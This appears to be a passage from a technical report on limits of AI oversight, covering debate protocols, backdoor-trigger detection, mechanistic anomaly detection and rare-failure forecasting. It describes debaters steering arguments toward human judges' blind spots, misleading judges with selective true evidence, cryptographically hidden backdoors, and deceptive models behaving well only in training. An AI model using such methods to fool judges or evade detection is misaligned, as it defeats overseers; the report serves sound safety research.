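That strategy looks ahead through every possible continuation before each round, which no real computer could do for a problem of any substantial size. So the bound already assumes that the debaters have unlimited compute. The remaining limit is statistical, because they have too few verdicts to learn from. If the dimension is infinite, no finite number of mistakes is enough. This happens, for example, when the judge's standard on each question is unrelated to its standards on the others, so past verdicts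 carry no information about the next answer.

### Two arguments, one of them decisive

Whether the debaters learn anything also depends on what they are trying to achieve. In one of the paper's examples, the same question comes up T times and Alice has two possible arguments, A and B. One of them is decisive, which means that the judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob says. If Alice uses the other, the judge simply rules as Bob suggests. The debaters know all this, but they know neither the correct answer nor which argument is decisive. Say that the answer is yes and the decisive argument is A:

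| Alice's answer and argument | Verdict if Bob agrees with Alice | Verdict if Bob contradicts Alice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes, A | yes | yes |
| yes, B | yes | no |
| no, A | yes | yes |
| no, B | no | yes |

Alice picks one of the four combinations at random, keeps it while it wins, and switches to an untried one when it loses. No strategy gives Alice a better worst case.

Earlier theory has each debater minimise its losses. But Bob might face an Alice who has the decisive argument, and would then lose every round. All of Bob's strategies have this same worst case, so the goal of minimising worst-case losses allows every one of them, including always agreeing with Alice. If Alice happens to start with "no, B", a Bob who agrees will let the wrong answer win forever. The chance of that start is one in four, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. (Alice can also arrive at "no,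 B" after losing with "no, A", which brings the figure to about T/3.)

Debaters can instead minimise *regret*, which counts only the losses they could have avoided. Rounds in which Alice has an irrefutable argument no longer count against Bob, and he can reduce his regret to zero by always contradicting her. Every combination except "yes, A" then loses. Alice tries 1.5 losing combinations on average before finding the winning one, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at most 1.5, compared with at least 250 for debaters who minimise losses.

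Debaters who cooperate do well here too. Bob argues "no" in the first two rounds while Alice tries A and then B. A "yes" verdict in either round means the answer is yes, and two "no" verdicts mean it is no. If Alice proposes "no" in the first round and "yes" in the second, at most one of these proposals is a mistake, so the dimension is 1.

In another example, competing debaters fail even when they minimise regret. The example mixes one easy question, which the judge always answers correctly, with an endless supply of hard ones. The debaters know the answers to the hard questions, but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will hold up, and a Bob who always objects wins half of those rounds. Alice therefore can't avoid a worst-case regret of T/2 over T rounds. A strategy that flips a coin every time the easy question comes up also counts as optimal, because its regret never exceeds T/2.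 If the easy question is the only one asked, this strategy makes T/2 mistakes, while cooperating debaters make at most one. This seems to be a fault of the worst-case criterion more than of adversarial debate, since an Alice who remembered the first verdict on the easy question would do much better on it and equally well on the hard ones.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers look into training with cooperating debaters. But this approach assumes that both debaters aim for the right answer, and debate was supposed to work without that assumption.

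### When some verdicts are wrong

So far the judge has made no errors. Now suppose that k of the verdicts are wrong. Lechner and colleagues show how many mistakes this can lead to, using an example with a single question and 4d possible arguments, where d is the dimension. If the correct answer is no, the judge always rules no. If the correct answer is yes, exactly one of the arguments convinces the judge, and the debaters don't know which. They can try two arguments per round, so trying them all takes 2d rounds. If Alice alternates between yes and no during those rounds, she makes d mistakes.

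Suppose, however, that the judge wrongly rules no the first k times the debaters use the convincing argument. They must then try each argument k + 1 times before they can dismiss it, and Alice's mistakes rise to d(k + 1). The paper proves that no strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor. It also proves that, for any set of judges with dimension d, some strategy keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16kd.

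Wrong feedback causes far fewer mistakes in ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each guess. If k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes about k mistakes plus terms of the order of √(kd) and d, where d is now the corresponding dimension for that kind of learning. With k = 1,000 and d = 100, and ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 mistakes, compared with 100,000 for learning from debate. In the debate example, the 1,000 wrong verdicts fall within some 200,000 rounds, so a judge who errs in 0.5% of the rounds can leave Alice wrong in half of them.

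This is a worst case, in which every error falls on the one argument that would have settled the question. If the judge instead missed that argument at random one time in ten, a judge shown each argument three times would recognize it at least once 99.9% of the time. So the damage depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

In a third example, the errors hide the answer completely. Each round brings a new question with the same correct answer. Each debater has two possible arguments, so there are four possible exchanges. Three lead to the right verdict and one, in an unknown position, leads to the wrong one. Debaters who argue at random therefore see the right answer in three-quarters of the verdicts. If they go with the majority of verdicts so far, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions follow.

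If the judge rules for the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters argue, the share of right verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The verdicts then look like fair coin flips whichever answer is correct, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the debaters stay at 50% however much data and compute they have. This limit is information-theoretic only because the errors in those rounds all favor the wrong answer. If the judge flipped a coin in those rounds instead, two-thirds of all verdicts would still be right, and the majority would reveal the answer.

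### Mistakes that people share

Human judges make both random and systematic errors. If each person has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 people will be right more than 99.99% of the time. But if 70% of people share a misconception, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, and asking more people will only make the wrong answer look more certain. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists several sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

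Training can make the problem worse, because it rewards a model for finding the questions that judges get wrong. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation leaves behind mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's error rate may therefore be far higher on the questions that trained debaters bring up than on ordinary questions.

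Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can move human judges. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. Then they rewrote one side's speeches to add words, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing that the speaker kept returning to. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether that side was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar estimated effects, but there was too little data to establish the effect of any one alone.

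Adding judges would not easily remove a shift of this size. In a case that would otherwise split people evenly, the side favored by the manipulation would get 58.6% of the votes, and a majority of 101 independent judges would side with it about 96% of the time. However, Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way, so an average debater's rhetoric may shift votes by less than 8.6 points.

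Debate can also correct mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known facts in science and technology before and after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. The two experiments are compatible, since a debate can supply facts the judge lacked and still favor the side with the better tricks. The debaters had not been trained against these judges, so accuracy may be lower than 57.6% when debaters have learned what persuades people.

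Voudouris proposes juries, which help when the jurors' errors are fairly independent and can amplify errors that jurors share. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern with AI jurors. When all the jurors were copies of one model and most were told to hold the same false belief, majority voting kept the error, and seven jurors did no better than three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on a seven-juror panel with different models and personas, but not on uniform panels. The experiment varied models and personas together, so it can't show which mattered.

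More rounds of argument help a weak judge up to a point. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on an AI judge's verdicts and tracked how well those verdicts matched the truth. Training with a weakened judge that heard a proposal, a criticism and a rebuttal led to nearly the same final accuracy as training with a standard judge that heard only the proposal and the criticism. But the weakened judge's verdicts started out less reliable and deteriorated about as fast as the standard judge's during training.

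### Debating with a judge who is sometimes wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) describes a debate protocol that allows for the judge's errors even if nobody knows where they are. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some population of questions. Before the debate, Bob marks up to that fraction of the questions as unreliable. Whenever a human answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited compute, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up despite errors on any such fraction of the questions. This resembles the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

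Bob's list of marked questions would be far too long to write down, so Hilton and Irving propose cross-examining a copy of Bob, saved at the start, about each question as it arises. They note that this copy would have to think through a great deal in advance, and they don't know what guarantee remains when the debaters have limited compute.

They also see a problem in choosing which questions to measure human error on. People may be wrong on only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate to those questions. Measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters actually ask would avoid this. These questions are easy to collect, but somebody still has to establish that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

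A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. One reply was to use teams of experts with more time as a reference, which works only if the experts don't share the judge's errors. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. This finds the most protection possible in a useful system, but the judge's errors may require more. The commenter also pointed out that any one debate may depend on only a tiny share of all possible questions. If Bob marks questions after hearing the topic, he may be able to mark all the relevant ones without exceeding ε, and then Alice can't win even with a good case.

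### Correct verdicts that leave the judge misled

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may be misled about other things. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who argues this deserves to win. But that debater can choose true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. The opposing debater has no reason to object, because nobody asked about the cause, and the judge may now believe something that the debate never tested. Training on verdicts does not discourage this choice of evidence, because the verdict is correct.

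Holland and colleagues analyse the effect in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice reports a probability for each of T steps and Bob objects if one is clearly wrong. Alice can shift every report by a small amount Δ, up if some hidden fact is true and down if it is false. Shifts below a fixed threshold barely change her chance of winning, but the information the transcript reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the fact is fully revealed. Under the protocol's most favourable settings, the threshold is 1/2,400, so the debate needs roughly six million steps, ignoring constants, to reveal most of the fact.

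The theorem measures how much a transcript reveals about a side question, but not whether the judge ends up with a false belief, which Holland and colleagues mention as a separate goal a debater could have. The bridge example is the more worrying version for oversight, but it is an illustration that they neither proved nor tested.

Their partial remedy lets Bob also object to a persistent drift over the last W steps. Averaging over those steps reduces random noise by a factor of √W, so Bob can detect much smaller shifts. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the debates she should win, while an Alice whose constant shift exceeds the new threshold wins at most one in 150. The judge must do more work to check such an objection. A debater who varied the direction of the shifts, or who selected evidence as in the bridge example, could still get past this test.

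### Agreeing on many objectives

The discussion so far covers one judge and one standard at a time, but real oversight involves many people who care about many things, and an AI system may need to learn what each person thinks about each thing. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes the simplest version of this problem, with one person and one robot. Each has private information and its own starting beliefs about which of D possible situations they are in. An objective gives every situation a score between 0 and 1, and the two take turns reporting the score they expect. After each report, the listener rules out the situations in which the speaker would have reported something else.

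The general version has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. The agents have to continue until, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with high probability. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that for some choices of objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method requires at least

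Ω(M · N² · log(1/ε)) bits of communication,

where Ω means "at least a constant times". The idea behind the formula is that each pair of agents needs about log(1/ε) bits to settle each objective, and the number of pairs grows as N².

The bound holds even for agents that reason perfectly, have unlimited compute, hear every message without noise and never misreport, so more compute cannot lower it. Nayebi calls the bound information-theoretic, but in this report's terms it is closer to a statistical limit, because the agents do reach agreement after enough messages.

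The bound depends heavily on M and N. Ignoring constants, it is about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, for 10 agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01. A thousand agents with a million objectives would need about 830 gigabytes. Communication becomes impossible in practice only when there are astronomically many objectives or agents, for example if every situation needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That follows if human values consist of that many separate objectives, but the theorem doesn't address whether they do. The bound also describes the worst case, and agents whose beliefs start out close may need very little communication.

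In a second result, the bound also depends on D, the number of possible situations. This result assumes that each bit of a message can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, and that the agents first establish shared starting beliefs by a particular standard method. The worst-case bound then rises to Ω(M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε))), where ν measures how far apart their beliefs were at the start. If it takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe a situation, D is 2^100, and even two agents with a single objective could never finish in practice unless ν is extremely small.

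Two agents with limited compute who can learn about each other's beliefs only by sampling may need e^D samples to notice a disagreement, if it concerns only a situation that one of them considers extremely unlikely. Nayebi infers from this that *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" in large sets of situations. The proof shows that sampling can miss a rare situation, but not that a system will find and exploit it.

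Nayebi's main way around these bounds is to reduce M by having people agree on a short list of the objectives that matter most for safety. Nayebi has proposed such a list for *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Developers could also delegate some objectives or introduce them gradually, and design communication methods that use regularities in the task. Agents might need fewer messages if they had to agree only on a particular measure of risk and not on every expected score. Finally, overseers could give up on uniform coverage and concentrate their checks on the situations where a failure would do the most harm, provided they can identify those situations.

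## Detecting hidden triggers in a model

An overseer can concentrate its checks on dangerous situations only if it recognises them, and hidden triggers make that difficult. A *trigger* is a rare input on which a model behaves differently than it does on almost all others, so ordinary tests are unlikely to include it. If someone tampers with a model to plant a trigger, the model has a *backdoor*. A model might also acquire a trigger in ordinary training, by learning to cooperate only while it appears to be in training.

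*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models trigger detection as a game with exact rules. Changing one feature of the game at a time produces each of the three limits on an overseer.

### The rules of the game

The game uses functions that answer yes or no. (A model that writes text fits this description if we read its output one bit at a time.) The functions come from a class that both players know, such as all decision trees up to some size. The moves are as follows:

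1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, and may disagree with the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender has to say which pair it is.

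The defender sees the whole function, including the weights if it is a neural network, and can run it on any number of random inputs, but never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. The defender's *confidence* is the chance of winning that it can guarantee against every attacker, so random guessing gives a confidence of 50%.

An auditor who must decide whether a model contains any trigger, without a particular input to check, has a harder task. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the model alone will reveal. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa study the same kind of setting in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Christiano and colleagues instead let the defender wait until an input arrives, as a monitor on a deployed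 model can.

### If the attacker picks the trigger

Without the random draw in the second move, the defender can be helpless. In an example adapted from the paper, with six-digit codes in place of strings of bits, each function in the class accepts exactly one of the million codes.

Suppose the attacker may choose both functions after seeing the trigger, which is 141421. As the clean function, the attacker takes the one that accepts 141421. As the altered function, the attacker takes one that accepts a random code, say 271828. The two functions disagree on only two codes in a million. A defender who receives the altered function sees that it accepts 271828, and has to judge the input 141421. But a defender in the clean case also sees a function that accepts one random code, together with another random code as the input. (If the attacker's random code happens to be the trigger itself, the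 attacker picks a different clean function, which keeps the match exact.)

The two cases therefore have the same distribution, so the limit is information-theoretic and the defender stays at 50%.

Under the real rules, the attacker must commit to the clean function before the trigger is drawn. Say the clean function accepts 271828, and the random trigger is again 141421. The altered function must then accept 141421. The defender can therefore report a trigger whenever the function accepts the input, because a clean function accepts only one code in a million. If all codes are equally likely, this defender loses about one game in a million. The class of functions is the same as before, and the clean and altered functions still agree almost everywhere.

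Any guarantee of detection thus requires a difference between the clean and altered cases, and in this game the random trigger provides that difference. If the trigger were not random, the defender would need other evidence, such as a copy of the function from before anyone could have altered it.

### How rare the changed inputs must be

Now suppose that the trigger is random and the defender has unlimited compute. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence the defender can guarantee is

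1 − Θ(VC × ε), or 50% if that is higher,

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof also gives constants. For a VC dimension of d, the confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. With a VC dimension of one million, this gives:

| Share of inputs changed (ε) | Best guaranteed confidence |
| --- | --- |
| one in a billion | between 98.5% and 99.95% |
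| one in 100 million | between 85% and 99.5% |
| one in 10 million | between 50% and 95% |
| one in a million | 50% |

When ε increases a thousandfold, the defender goes from near certainty to doing no better than chance. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, where the researchers did this work. A network with a VC dimension of one million is therefore small by current standards.

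The defender achieves the lower figures by learning and voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the suspect function's answers.
2. Learn a new function from these examples, and use it to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh examples and take a majority vote. If the majority disagrees with the suspect function, report a trigger.

Nearly all the examples fall on inputs where the clean and altered functions agree, so the new function approximates the clean one and probably gives the clean answer on the trigger. Each batch needs enough examples for learning, but few enough that it usually avoids the changed inputs. With 1/(5ε) examples, the chance that a batch includes a changed input is at most one in five, and the vote makes up for the bad batches.

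If ε is one in a billion, each batch can have 200 million examples. That is 200 times the VC dimension, so the learner in the proof is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. If ε is one in a million, a batch can have only 200,000 examples, a fifth of the VC dimension, which is too few to guarantee anything.

No other strategy can help the defender in that case. By the definition of VC dimension, there are a million inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The attacker can make these inputs about equally likely, choose a random labelling as the clean function, and flip the trigger's label. The result looks normal because it is also a random labelling.

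The defender cannot learn the trigger's original label by running the altered function, no matter how many times. With the clean function's labels for three million random inputs, the defender would have about a 95% chance of seeing it. The defender lacks this clean data, so the limit is statistical.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence in which the defender picks a random function from the class, with a strong preference for functions that agree closely with the suspect one, and compares the two on the input. If the defender sets the preferences suitably, its confidence is at least 1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))). This is slightly worse than with voting, but the defence needs only one draw instead of many rounds of learning from scratch. Developers might be able to approximate that draw by making small random changes to a network's weights.

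### When the defender has limited time

The learner in the voting proof takes exponential time, so the theorem shows only what could be inferred from the evidence with unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence short of certainty, provided ε is small enough.

A class of functions is *efficiently PAC learnable* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm will probably find a nearly correct function from random examples. The defender can use this algorithm in the voting strategy, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

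The negative result concerns circuits of logic gates whose size is at most polynomial in the length of the input. It assumes that two cryptographic tools exist:

- A *one-way function* is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, as SHA-256 appears to be.
- An *indistinguishability obfuscator* rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. Given the rewritten versions of two circuits that do the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell which is which. *Obfuscation* (2026) describes this as "hiding the code, not the data".

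If both exist, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. Some attacker can keep every polynomial-time defender's confidence at most negligibly above 50%.

The altered circuit in this theorem differs from the clean one only on the trigger, so with 100-bit inputs, ε is 2^−100. Even if the VC dimension were a trillion, a defender with unlimited compute would lose fewer than one game in 10^16. The defender therefore has enough information to win almost every game, and the only obstacle is that the computation is infeasible.

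ARC points out that circuits can express essentially everything neural networks can. But the theorem is about the worst case an attacker can find in a very large class, so it does not imply that triggers in typical networks are undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues say that existing backdoor constructions that use obfuscation are far from practical. AISI asks whether the hardness results would change for models that consist of a small circuit on top of heuristic functions, since most encryption techniques require large circuits.

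Sometimes a defender doesn't need to detect triggers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues studied defenders who compute a corrected answer for every input, whether or not it is a trigger, and found efficient methods for functions that are close to linear or polynomial.

### A defence that costs one evaluation

For decision trees, the defender can do much better than learn and vote. A decision tree checks one bit of the input, uses the result to choose the next bit to check, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree never checks the same bit twice, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k. The defender runs the tree once on the input and reports a trigger if the leaf is too deep.

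For example, with trees of up to 1,000 leaves, a target confidence of 99% and an ε below one in 10 billion, the right rule is to report a trigger at depth 17 or more.

A clean tree sends less than 1% of random inputs to a depth of 17 or more. Each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 131,072, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves.

An altered tree, however, almost always has to send the trigger to a leaf deeper than 16, so the defender catches it. The trigger is random, so in the clean tree it reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less more than 99% of the time. If its leaf in the altered tree were also at depth 16 or less, the two paths would check at most 32 bits between them. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits would follow the same two paths and get different answers from the two trees. At least one input in 4.3 billion would match, which is more than ε allows.

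This takes no more time than running the tree and requires no examples. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples alone. Fast algorithms exist if the learner can choose the inputs, but they need far more than one run of the tree. The proof requires uniform inputs, or at least inputs whose bits are independent.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the way a function arrives at its answer. They would like one for richer classes of functions, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats the obvious generalisation, which is to look for logic gates that receive a combination of inputs they would seldom receive on random data. His formula differs from a simple clean formula on a single input, yet on random data every gate in it receives every combination at least one time in eight. Written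 differently, the same formula contains a part that is almost never active, so a defender might have to rewrite formulas before checking them.

It is also unclear how often defence is easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, but they built it from random functions and regard it as contrived. AISI lists finding a natural class of this kind as a central theoretical challenge. One candidate is shallow circuits, in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

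### From planted triggers to deceptive models

The researchers study backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. In this analogy, the clean function is a fully cooperative model, the altered function is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that lets the model detect that it is no longer in training.

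A model that misbehaved on one in a million inputs would do so about a thousand times in a billion training examples, and training would probably correct it. ARC therefore argues that ε must be small compared with 1/VC, assuming that developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters. Under the statistical theorem, a defender with unlimited compute should then be able to detect triggers.

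But learning and voting works because fresh examples are likely to miss a random trigger. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation. If ordinary training produced one deceptive model, training new models on its answers may produce more of them, and they would then give the same answers as the suspect model when the trigger appears. ARC concludes that the strategy seems to rely on this difference between the two kinds of trigger. It expects the same problem with other methods that look for a more "normal" function near the suspect one, because those methods may also favour deceptive reasoning.

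The theorem about circuits applies less directly to trained networks, because ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation. However, people understand little of how most trained networks work internally, so a trigger can be well hidden without cryptography. The theorem doesn't cover how hard such a trigger is to find in practice, which is an empirical question.

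Mechanistic defences may transfer better. If a defender could find the part of a model that detects whether it is in training, it wouldn't matter how the trigger arose. So far the examples cover only simple classes of model, such as decision trees, which are very different from neural networks.

### What training data could add

Developers can observe how a model was trained, while the defender in the game sees only the finished model. In the theorem about circuits, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. ARC takes this as a reason to think information about training might make detection feasible even when a model is obfuscated. It suggests a version of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation.

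Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result of this kind for more limited attackers, who can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. The rest of the training procedure is public. The procedure has to learn from the labelled examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule that identifies them. If that rule is too hard for any fast algorithm to learn, the attacker can't install it this way, so obfuscation isn't an obstacle here.

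Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the rule amounted to solving a cryptographic problem.

The defender in this result needs a representative set of inputs, correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Some labels can be wrong, but if a quarter are, the theoretical number of examples needed quadruples. Access to a model's weights doesn't provide these labels. Kaneko expects them to come from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour or from investigations after an incident.

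A deceptive model is a worse case, because it may have behaved well on every training example. Its training data would then contain no examples of the trigger. Developers would need other information from the training process, such as how the model's internal reasoning changed over time.

### Measuring unusual internal activity

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is an attempt to recognise triggers in real networks without relying on the rules of the game. A detector records a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, and flags a new input if the activity it causes looks unusual. The overseer doesn't have to know in advance what the misbehaviour will be.

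*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested such detectors on models that researchers had trained to answer correctly in some contexts and make systematic errors in others. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

On addition problems, the best results were close to perfect. One detector scores each input by how isolated its activity in the model is compared with its neighbours'. It reached 1.000 on a model from Meta and 0.999 on one from Mistral when it combined all the layers. Single layers were less reliable, averaging 0.855 on the Mistral model. Another detector, which measures the distance from typical activity, reached 1.000 in layer 25 of the Mistral model but averaged 0.891 across layers. A developer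 with no known anomalies to test on wouldn't know to use layer 25.

A detector that separates the cases perfectly on a simple task like addition can do poorly on another task. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one input in a million is a trigger and the detector wrongly flags one ordinary input in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for every real trigger.

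A detector that learns only from ordinary inputs has no general guarantee of success at *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. If it flags 1% of ordinary inputs, it will miss any anomalies that resemble the other 99%, and data on ordinary inputs can't rule out such anomalies. Even a detector that knew the distributions of both ordinary and anomalous inputs would make mistakes where they overlap, and one that has seen only ordinary inputs can't do better.

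A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the anomalies, just as the game needs a random trigger. Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that misbehaviour comes with internal activity that is rare on ordinary inputs. If it does, more data and compute can improve the detector. If the recorded activity has the same distribution whether or not the model misbehaves, the limit is information-theoretic, so more data and compute won't help and the overseer has to record something else.

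### What the computational limit depends on

The theorem about circuits depends on unproven assumptions. Proving it without any assumptions would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. If P equaled NP, there would be a fast way to find a small circuit that fits a set of labelled examples, because checking whether a given circuit fits them is fast. Polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently learnable, and therefore efficiently defendable.

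However, proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to establish the theorem, because it would show only that every fast algorithm fails on some cases of certain problems. A one-way function requires problems that are hard on typical cases, and the attacker must be able to generate those cases along with their solutions.

The theorem also assumes that an obfuscator exists. According to *Obfuscation*, researchers proved in 2001 that an ideal obfuscator, whose output reveals nothing except the program's answers, is impossible. They then spent about twenty years trying to build the weaker kind that the theorem uses, and many attempts failed. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai, which is secure if several well-studied problems are as hard as they appear.

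Researchers can be wrong about which problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*, a 1999 conjecture about the standard NP problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Under the hypothesis, for formulas with n variables and clauses of three literals, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, which needs only about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent.

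This still grows faster than any polynomial, and the theorem about circuits does not assume the hypothesis. There is also no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store.

A month later, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Much of it relies on *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations that contain small errors. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are versions with extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption more efficient but may give attackers more to work with. The main result is a faster quantum algorithm for some of these structured versions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s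 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, makes it possible to say which assumptions are affected:

| Assumption | Situation after the November 2026 results |
| --- | --- |
| Structured LWE is hard for quantum computers | Weakened for some versions by a quasi-polynomial attack |
| Structured LWE is hard for ordinary computers | No improved attack in Anthropic's results; separate work based on OpenAI's refutation gives slightly faster attacks |
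| Unstructured LWE is hard | No improved attack, and stronger theoretical support |
| One-way functions exist | Unproved and not refuted |
| Indistinguishability obfuscators exist | Unproved and not refuted |
| P and NP differ | Open |

"Quasi-polynomial" here means that the number of steps grows like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. For n = 256, the value used in the US standards, 256^(log₂ 256) is 2^64. This figure leaves out the constants, and CIRG estimates that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of those standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG, however, expects improvements in the near future.

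The theorem about hidden triggers is unaffected for now. Some candidate one-way functions, including SHA-256, are not based on lattices. The 2021 obfuscator relies on unstructured LWE and on assumptions about other problems, and a later version by the same researchers does not use LWE.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the new post-quantum standards. If the weaknesses turned out to affect a problem on which the known obfuscators depend, researchers would need another obfuscator to support the theorem. The defender would still need a fast method that finds the trigger, because breaking an obfuscator removes only one reason to think that detection is infeasible.

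## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will fail. The obvious method is to run the model many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n and smaller when p is higher, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

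A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.3%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million. Even a rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a day for a system that handles a billion queries a day. For a 95% chance of a day without a failure, the rate has to be below about one in 20 billion, and showing that takes about 60 billion trials without a failure.

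### Extrapolating from near misses

A query that gets a harmless answer might still produce a harmful one once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. For a specific harmful sentence, they calculate it from the probability the model gives to each next word, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without running the model a million times.

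The method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to larger numbers of queries. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If the scores −log(−log p), where p is a query's elicitation probability, have a common type of tail called Gumbel, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

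Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, and the worst in a billion would do so 45% of the time.

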